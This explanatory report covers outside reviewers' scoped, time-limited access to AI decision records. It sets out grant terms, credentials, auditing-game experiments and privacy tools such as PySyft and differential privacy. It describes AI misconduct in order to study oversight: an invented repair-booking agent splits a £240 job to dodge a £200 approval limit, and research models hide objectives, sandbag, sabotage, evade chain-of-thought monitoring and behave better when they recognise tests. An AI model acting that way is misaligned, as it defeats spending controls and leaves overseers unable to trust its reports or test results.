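# Time-limited, scoped access for outside reviewers of AI decision records

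## What outside reviewers ask to see and how access is limited

Companies that build or run AI systems keep decision records, which store the requests a system received, the text the model wrote while working towards an answer, the actions it took and the reply it gave. People outside the company increasingly want to read these records. An auditor may want to know whether a safety control works in practice, and a court may need to establish how a harmful answer came about. Companies rarely hand over everything, because the same files contain trade secrets, security details and private messages from users. Instead, outsiders get access to part of the records for a set period, with conditions on what they may open, copy and publish.

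In 2025, an outside reviewer could still complete a review without reading a decision record. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes two reviews by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In one, METR read OpenAI's account of how it had tested whether gpt-oss-120b could become dangerous after further training, and based its recommendations on the documents alone. In the other, METR assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, working mainly from written answers, interviews and a checklist. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, more direct access that year by letting it read the reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. By early 2026, developers in a METR pilot were sharing internal models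 and their unedited reasoning under agreed terms, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

### One run, layer by layer

In an invented case, a housing association uses an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, to book repairs. Its instructions let it spend up to £200 on a call-out without a manager's approval. On a Saturday morning, a tenant writes that the boiler has failed. The only engineer free that day charges £240. The agent books the engineer for two jobs of £120 each and gives the tenant a time. The transcript, which records that run in order, might look like this.

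| Layer | What it contains | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions, with the £200 limit, and the tenant's message | Which rules applied, and whether the model had them in front of it |
| Chain of thought | "Approvals desk closed until Monday. Two jobs of £120 would each go through." | Whether the agent seems to have split the job to avoid the limit |
| Tool calls | Two booking requests, £120 each, same address, same hour | What the agent did, whatever it wrote |
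| Output | "An engineer will visit today at 4 pm." | What the tenant learned |
| Log entry | Saturday, 10:42; model version; "approval not required", twice | When it happened, on which model, and whether the spending check ran |

Someone who saw only the output would find a quick and helpful reply. The tool calls show that the agent split the job, but a software fault that sent bookings in half-price pairs would have left the same trace. If the agent could not edit the log, the log shows that the spending check ran twice and worked as designed, checking one booking at a time. Only the chain of thought offers evidence of why the agent split the job, and a reviewer would need the prompt to know that there was a rule to get round.

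Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank these layers of evidence by how fast they disappear in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The contents of the processor's memory go first, within or between requests. Next is the context window, the full text the model had when it answered, including any documents the software had fetched for it. This text usually disappears with the request unless the operator saves it. Logs survive if someone turned logging on. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data last longest, but the developer holds them, so the people who first notice harm often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it. Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding in which a company deletes key data under its ordinary retention schedule before anyone investigates. A reviewer is therefore better off asking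 the company to preserve the files before asking to see them.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can tell from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI measures monitorability. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2×2=4, which makes the text less than fully faithful, but a reader who knows that 2×2=4 can still follow it. Davies and Bearman list three gaps that do mislead readers: the model may settle on an answer and write a justification afterwards; it may need to write in order to compute, even though the words do not match the computation; or it may hide content in its choice of words (steganography).

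The measurements suggest that a chain of thought can give reviewers good leads but is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), judged the monitoring of such text promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. In March 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but by September its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, largely on the evidence of tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. Part of the change was in the model's measured ability to control its own chain of thought, which rose from 16.1% to 60.9% according to the trade news site Forkast. The UK government's AI Security Institute has seen the same trend across developers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends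 in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to an institute figure relayed in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest mathematics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved with no written working would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for earlier models. Even when the reasoning is written down, readers can misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer for 59 security problems. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. If the repairs agent writes that it is splitting a job to avoid approval,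 a reviewer can follow that up in the tool calls, but the absence of such a statement is little evidence that the agent did not split the job.

### Black box, grey box, white box

With black-box access, a reviewer sees only inputs and outputs. For the repairs agent, the reviewer would write to it as a tenant would and read the replies. Grey-box access adds logs, reasoning, tool calls or other partial internals, which covers roughly everything in the table above. With white-box access, the reviewer can also examine the model's weights and internal computation.

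Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical incident at all three levels of access. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model, with white-box access, links the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples in the training data. The firm, with grey-box access, compares prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and then discovers that the supplier has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels rather than measuring them, but the ranking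 makes sense because several causes can produce identical outputs.

The labels are too loose to use in a contract without definitions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count logs as grey-box material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the three levels as cumulative but puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, training details and internal documents. Two parties could agree to "grey-box access" but disagree about whether it includes the logs.

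The term "reasoning" is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as the provider's summary, and the explanation a user reads. A summary may omit the hesitations and reversals that a reviewer would use to judge the model's confidence, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's ordinary customers could see only summaries as of May 2026, while Anthropic's default display varied by model and omitted the reasoning for some. Anyone who wants the raw text from OpenAI has to request special access, and the developer largely decides whether to grant it.

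### What each side is protecting

The company's first worry is its weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Davies and Bearman point out that rival developers could train their own models on raw reasoning, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. They also quote Anthropic's warning that sharing details of a model's architecture carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Documents on security controls are sensitive because an attacker who knows exactly how a check works can plan around it. In the invented case, anyone who read the approval software's specification would know to split the bill.

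A company can decide to risk its own trade secrets, but its users' private information is not the company's to give away. The tenant who wrote about the boiler, for example, may have mentioned a sick child or unpaid rent.

Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that learns them can train its next model on them. This may happen by accident, since every question a reviewer sends through the company's systems creates a new decision record that the company holds. An agreement therefore has to limit what the company may do with the reviewer's prompts. Reviewers also need to protect their independence. A company that chooses which transcripts a reviewer reads can strongly influence the conclusion, even if it doesn't alter any files.

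Gomez and colleagues describe a trade-off for audits. Staff auditors can work inside the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to share sensitive material with it. For cases where evidence is missing, Gomez and colleagues borrow a distinction from professional auditing between "reasonable assurance", a conclusion that rests on sufficient evidence, and the weaker "limited assurance". They say an auditor who could not see the technical records should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the findings.

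### The fields of an access grant

An access grant can be thought of as a form with seven fields. The example below is for a two-week outside review of the repairs agent.

| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who | Two named reviewers from an audit firm; no substitutes without written consent |
| Which records | All 6,200 runs from April in which the agent booked a repair: prompts, raw chain of thought, tool calls, outputs and logs, with codes in place of names and addresses. No weights |
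| For what question | Did the agent get round the £200 limit, how, and how often? |
| From when to when | 1 June, 09:00, to 15 June, 09:00 |
| On which device | Two laptops from the association, with clipboard, external drives and screen capture switched off |
| What may leave | Counts and up to twenty short extracts, after a privacy check of at most three working days |
| What ends it | The closing date, a breach of these terms, or the reviewers' withdrawal; an unwelcome finding does not |

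Small choices in such a form can determine what the reviewers find. Each address needs the same code throughout. If the software protected privacy by giving every booking a new code, the reviewers could not see that two £120 jobs were for the same boiler. The scope has to cover all the runs in the period, or a random sample that the reviewers draw themselves. Otherwise, they cannot work out how often the problem occurs. The privacy check needs its three-day limit because a company with no deadline could hold back an extract until people lost interest in it.

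The closing date also caps how much reviewers can read. A search of the tool calls will quickly find every split booking, but other ways around the limit, including ones nobody has thought of, turn up only through reading. Two people reading seven hours a day for ten working days, at six minutes a transcript, get through 1,400 of the 6,200 transcripts. If they pick those at random and April contained eleven such evasions, they would miss all eleven about 6% of the time. A language model could read the rest, but then the grant has to specify which model and where it runs, because sending it the transcripts is itself a disclosure.

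### Making the limits hold

Each reviewer needs a named account, because a shared login would make it impossible to tell later who had opened what. The account should have only the permissions the reviewer's task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of access for auditors. Generalists would read policies and governance documents through the company's normal systems. Technical evaluators could examine model weights, red-teaming logs (records of staged attacks on the model) and evidence from security incidents, but only in a clean room, a controlled environment with no outside network and no export of data. They cite as a precedent the US Federal Reserve, which restricts confidential supervisory information by role, purpose and sensitivity.

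Short-lived credentials let software enforce the closing date. The reviewer's laptop receives a digital pass that lasts, say, one hour, whereas a password would work until an administrator remembered to disable it. When the pass expires, the laptop requests another, and the server checks whether the account is still on the list and the grant is still in force. From 09:00 on 15 June, the server refuses these requests. If the association removes a reviewer from the list before then, that reviewer's access ends within an hour.

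A rate limit guards against bulk copying. The two readers in the invented review manage 140 transcripts a day between them, so a cap of 200 a day would not slow them down, but a thief with their logins would need a month to copy the full set. According to Gomez and colleagues, Apollo's access was limited for the same reason, to allow inspection while preventing large-scale extraction.

The last control is the access log, a list of who opened which file and when. The company can use it to spot misuse, and the reviewers can use it to prove how much they were able to see. The log also reveals what the reviewers are focusing on, so a manager who notices that both spent Thursday on Saturday-morning bookings can guess what they have found and start preparing a defence. An agreement can reduce that risk by keeping the log with security staff who have no part in running the agent and may consult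 it only for a suspected breach.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation means ending a reviewer's access before or at its expiry date. It only prevents the reviewer from opening more files. A reviewer who has learned that the spending check looks at one booking at a time will still know it on 16 June, and a photograph of the screen taken with a private phone stays on the phone. The company can demand a signed statement that the reviewer has deleted all copies, and can sue if the statement proves false, but neither step brings the information back. A narrow scope, a slow rate of access and a device that cannot export files therefore matter most, because they act before anything leaks.

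Losing access also makes it harder for the reviewers to defend their findings. If they publish in July and the association replies that they misread a transcript, they can no longer open it to check. Running the agent again may not settle the dispute because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress, model behaviour varies from run to run and the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it, but say the field still lacks this capability. A simpler precaution is available now. On the first day, the association can give the reviewers a hash of each transcript, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It can then keep the transcripts for an agreed period after publication and let the same two reviewers back in to answer a challenge.

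## Auditing experiments that compare levels of access

Narrowing a reviewer's access lowers the risk of a leak but makes some faults harder to find. Researchers can measure this effect by training a known fault into a model, giving reviewers different kinds of access and counting how many find it. They call such experiments auditing games.

The games bear on the argument in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and has to guess which inputs will cause trouble. An auditor with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to cause trouble, look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and train the model further to see what it can do. With training data, documentation and the company's own test results, an auditor can check how the company built the model and aim tests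 at likely weak spots. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists black-box access as typical for independent researchers and civil society groups, and grey-box access for trusted third-party auditors.

### Four teams look for a hidden aim

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and described it in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives". Its researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they invented 52 biases for these programs and taught the model about them. One was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers then trained the model to conceal its aim when asked.

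Four teams who did not know the aim investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the aim. The fourth could only send requests through the API, the interface that customers' software uses, and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, spoke of human teams spending "a few days" on audits of this kind.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it rests on one model and a single team with narrow access. It also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the successful teams had both. One technique that exposed the model's hidden aim required neither. Researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Because the concealment training had covered only its replies, the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the aim. This technique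 requires control over the raw text that marks whose turn it is, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. Two reviewers with "black-box access" may therefore have quite different chances of finding a hidden aim, depending on the interface.

Concealment training may also close that shortcut easily. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the original, writing as the user revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and describing the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. In the replica, both rates fell to nearly zero after concealment training. However, one of the model's internal features, a recurring pattern in its computation, was still active whenever the model exploited a bias. Nobody played the auditing game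 on the replica, so it is unclear whether a team would have recognised what the feature meant.

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided this limit by having AI agents replay the original game many times. An agent working alone found the aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

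### More models, and a different answer

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, seems to point the other way. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, made-up citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour.

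The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. All three were black-box tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the audited model. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

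Part of the disagreement with the 2025 game comes from the labels. *AuditBench* counts forcing the first words of the model's reply and having it continue raw text as black-box tools, though a company's public chat service may not permit all of this. The results also depend on the investigator's skill as well as the information it receives. In one case, an internals tool pointed to the formatting of programming-contest problems, a strong clue that the model was writing code to pass specific tests. The investigator missed the clue and asked general questions about puzzles, so a more skilled one might have learned more from the same access.

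Some investigators could chat with the model and also received 50 transcripts of earlier automated tests, with summaries. They succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less than with chat alone. Those who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often and tended to pursue whatever the summaries mentioned. They were better at detecting some behaviours, such as deferring to users who were wrong, but missed others that chat alone would have exposed. Summaries that a company writes for human reviewers could similarly narrow their search.

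*AuditBench* did not test access to training data, which has helped auditors more consistently. The winning teams' access in 2025 included training data, and searching it was key for the agents that replayed their game. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits of models with a hidden political loyalty detected nothing until the auditors knew whom the model favoured, while a check of the training data picked out planted examples. The case for going beyond black-box access is therefore strongest for training data, which a company could show a reviewer without exposing the weights.

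### Widening access one step at a time

Auditing games usually change several things at once. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho separately varied how far an auditor can see into the model, how many queries the auditor may make and how much computing power the auditor has. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task, and they measured its computing power by its size.

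Goyal and colleagues gave a probe increasing levels of access to a model for three tasks. The probe first received only the model's output, then also the numerical scores behind that output, and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's computation, working back from the output towards the input.

| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in what the model predicts on average? | Does the reported answer belong to the input that the auditor sent? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
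| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Steps of access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Amount of data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
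| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie, or swapped answer, a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

For fairness, access to the model's internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. This is because the gap between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone. An auditor measuring this gap could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to internals.

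Deeper access did help detect swapped answers, where a developer who wants to pass an audit feeds the model a more convenient input and reports that answer as the real one. Goyal and colleagues chose plausible substitutes, and a probe that saw only predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries it made. Averaged over all the amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting score of roughly 0.69 is well short of reliable. The simulated developer also cheated in a simple way, handing over genuine internals from the wrong input without trying to forge any. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test this.

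For detecting lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the probe scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Without it, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, which was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give a reviewer of Mistral too little access.

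These scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from someone who had announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67 on these other lies, and the score on one kind was close to guessing. More transcripts tended to lower the scores further, and more access also lowered them for some kinds of lie, probably because the probes learned details peculiar to their training examples. A reviewer who relies on such a detector would need evidence that it works on the kind of deception under investigation.

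The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, so their results are weak evidence about large models. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well a typical probe would do, although better methods might also achieve more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues left training data, weights and deployment logs to later work, so the levels of access they compared omit much of what a decision record holds. The experiments cannot show what a reviewer would gain from a chain of thought or a list of tool calls.

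### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes an earlier study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an agent, had a hit rate of 0.95 at telling tests from real tasks. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

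Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI-auditing organisation AVERI, uses models' ability to recognise tests as its main argument for access to their internals. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result could mean that the model is safe or that it spotted the test, and the outputs will look the same in both cases. The chain of thought helps if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Otherwise, only its activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, might reveal that suspicion.

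The best evidence that this recognition changes behaviour comes from a project that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The unedited test was enough to show that o3 acted covertly, but the rate it measured was little more than half the rate found with the passages removed. The researchers needed permission to alter the model's reasoning mid-run, which is more than read-only access to a transcript but less than having the weights.

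Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview for evidence that a model can suspect it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic's tools found signs of this unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the activations, permission to train the model further and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to reduce a model's test awareness wherever the company's own staff can.

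Apollo Research has a stake in this, since it tests models for the companies that make them. Its evidence supports the claim that black-box tests can understate bad behaviour. But it also tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, which goes well beyond what the o3 figures show. Readings from activations are not a settled standard for checking outputs either. The 6.5% figure comes partly from probes, and Goyal and colleagues found that a probe can do badly outside the conditions it was trained on.

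Reviewers can also get around the problem of models recognising tests by reading records of real use, which does not require access to internals. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test has no such reason when a real tenant's boiler fails on a Saturday. The repairs agent's April transcripts would show how it behaved with real tenants that month, but not how it would act in situations that did not come up, so reviewers still need tests.

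### What outputs and logs can settle

Reviewers can tell from tool calls and logs whether the repairs agent split jobs, and how often, because the fault lies in the actions themselves. In an experiment at Anthropic, transcripts were also enough to expose much more serious misconduct, as long as the model did not hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

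Bowman got all five right. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually marked individual incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, obscured those cases. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and in one of them the model's reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. A reviewer with only the summaries and averages would probably have cleared the other two saboteurs.

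Concealment makes auditing much harder, even with a full record. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors who had the trace of a whole research project still had trouble telling sabotaged work from honest work.

The hardest conclusion to support is that a model is not hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A company or regulator that relied on such a model's test results would underestimate its capabilities. Two of the five models were sandbagging, and the auditors had 160 person-hours to find out which. They could read transcripts, question the models and probe their activations, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged one of the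 sandbaggers to be the only model fit for release. The probes had flagged that sandbagger, but they had also raised false alarms, so the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the warning.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single worked example of a test question was enough to bring out its full ability. This sometimes improved an honest model too, so a better score was not proof of sandbagging. The auditors caught the sandbagger they had earlier cleared, but became less sure of the other one, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying the method on two of the tests or on one of the honest models. Later analysis suggested that, with those runs, they would probably have caught both sandbaggers and dropped their suspicion of that honest model.

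## Data clean rooms and remote queries

The transcripts in these experiments came from tests, so auditors could read them without intruding on anyone's privacy. Records of real use contain customers' messages, and a company may want to answer a reviewer's question without revealing those messages. It could set up a data clean room, where the reviewer runs approved analyses and takes out only approved results. It could also accept remote queries, where the reviewer sends code, the company runs it on the records, and the reviewer receives only the result.

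Some clean rooms are physical buildings. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for research on private data, describes the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else* (2023). A researcher with special sworn status leaves all electronics outside, works on a secure computer and leaves without the results. An employee then reviews the researcher's code, runs it and sends the researcher the output. Other clean rooms are online. European law has a similar arrangement called a secure processing environment.

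A clean room may open only for a fixed period, after which the operator deletes the data and the code. In *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, OpenMined objects that this makes studies hard to repeat and that researchers take on legal liability for data they can see.

### From mock data to an approved result

OpenMined's alternative is PySyft, a free library for the programming language Python that handles remote queries. Its tutorial walks through an audit of a small log of prompts and replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

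1. The owner starts a server and loads two tables, the real log and a mock log with the same columns but made-up values.
2. The reviewer opens an account and downloads the mock log.
3. The reviewer writes code and tests it on the mock log. In the tutorial, the code has another model score GPT-2's replies for toxicity.
4. The reviewer asks permission to run the code once, on one named table.
5. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock log, and either asks for changes or runs it on the real log.
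6. The owner looks at the result and, if satisfied, places it on the server for the reviewer to download.

This gives the reviewer more freedom than an ordinary API, which supports only the queries its designers planned for. In the hypothetical review of the repairs agent, the code might group bookings by address and hour, then count the groups in which every booking was under £200 but the total was over £200.

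The last step is the weak point because the owner sees the answer before the reviewer does. If the housing association dislikes the count, it can refuse to release it and cite privacy as the reason. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that owners in all deployments so far could reject any question, and they suggest laws that would require companies to accept important research. A simpler safeguard would be to have the owner decide after seeing only the code and the mock result. If the owner approves, the server would then release the real result automatically. An earlier version of the software, described in *Syft 0.5* (2021), already let owners approve requests either by hand or through a preset policy.

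The owner can also see from the code, as from an access log, what the reviewer suspects. An association that received the query above could repair its spending check before the report came out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy poorly, which makes it harder to trust their independence and their results. Running PySyft inside a secure enclave can hide more from the owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Double Blind Evals* to keep test questions secret.

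### Trials on LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The first trials on social media platforms came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Its members had promised to examine whether recommendation algorithms lead users towards extremist content. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, four outside researchers queried data from LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion in the first phase, which ended on 11 November 2023. Their questions were less contentious than the one the coalition had promised to examine.

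LinkedIn made about 70 million rows available. Each recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, the open-source project whose privacy software the researchers used. The researchers asked how different industries fared in the feed and how the choice of algorithm affected the job advertisements people saw. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that posts from technology, finance and law appeared at two to three times those industries' share of US employment. It presents this as proof that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias, but the same gap would appear if people in these industries used LinkedIn more. A table of top-ranked posts cannot separate the two explanations, because it leaves out the posts the algorithm ranked lower.

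The researchers also measured how unevenly the algorithms spread attention, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets an equal share and approaches 1 if a single item gets everything. LinkedIn's AI ranker scored 0.31 and its traditional ranker scored 0.28, each plus or minus 0.02. The ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the AI ranker concentrates attention more. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68, and the top 10% of videos received 75% of its recommendations.

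Dailymotion supplied 10 million recommendation records and its own "suggestiveness score", which combined signals of violence and sexual content. The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's three algorithms promoted suggestive videos at different rates. The main one, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range, while the other two recommended none that scored above 0.5. Beers and Toner summarise the finding as reassuring because the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. But the researchers had to trust the score. If it rated some violent videos as harmless, the error would have affected every query. Wagh and colleagues suggest that Dailymotion separated the content deliberately, to protect advertisers or comply with regulations, but a reviewer would have to ask the engineers for the reason because the logs can show only that a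 cut-off exists.

LinkedIn set a privacy budget, a mathematical limit on what the answers could reveal, while Wagh and colleagues say that Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed each query by hand. The UK government case study, however, describes all the queries as having the mathematical protection. Whether Dailymotion's queries had it matters to the company's users, because a human reviewer may not notice that several acceptable answers identify someone when combined.

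The LinkedIn trial also showed a problem with mock data. The researchers needed it to write working queries, but LinkedIn's mock table was smaller and tidier than the real one, with few extreme values. Code that suited the mock table had problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to find out what the real data looked like.

The project's total cost is hard to judge. Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the research, according to OpenMined, but neither Wagh and colleagues nor the UK government case study gives the hours that the platforms' staff spent preparing data and checking code. According to the case study, the project showed that such software can reduce the cost of outside access, but PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help, so a company trying it alone would probably have needed more time.

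### Searching training data without reading it

Auditing games gave strong reason to let reviewers examine training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to test whether an outside evaluator could do this without seeing the documents. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, with some material from the UK's AI Safety Institute on biological agents. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the evaluator wanted to know whether a model trained on this collection would have had access to knowledge about particular agents. The project used a common soil bacterium, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as stand-ins for more dangerous agents.

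The evaluator wrote a keyword search that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary. The search worked fairly well for the bacterium: 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant, and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For RSV, only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. For influenza, 21% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 43% of the relevant ones.

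These results show whether the collection contained the material, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how much it contained. The project could calculate the error rates only because it already knew which documents were relevant, which a reviewer of a real company's data would not know. EleutherAI therefore recommends that evaluators test a search method on other data first. It also suggests that a developer could release a small sample of documents, which would let the evaluator see, for instance, that many of the missed documents concerned commercial products and laboratory reagents. The project took "several months", but EleutherAI does not say how many people worked on it.

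### How answers add up

Answers that are harmless separately can disclose something private together. Suppose the housing association approves a count of April's split bookings and, a week later, the same count without 12 Mill Lane. If the answers are 40 and 39, the reviewer knows that the agent split that tenant's repair.

Differential privacy limits such disclosures by adding random noise to each answer. The definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

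Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When ε is small, the two probabilities have to be close, so the answer gives little away about whether the extra record was there.

For a count, the software usually draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is

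b = Δ / ε,

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the true answer. Adding or removing one run changes a count of flagged runs by at most 1, so Δ is 1. If the association wanted to protect each tenant, and a tenant could have up to three runs in April, Δ would be 3 and the noise would be three times as large. The chance that the noise exceeds some amount t in either direction is e^(−t/b), which puts 95% of answers within about 3b of the truth.

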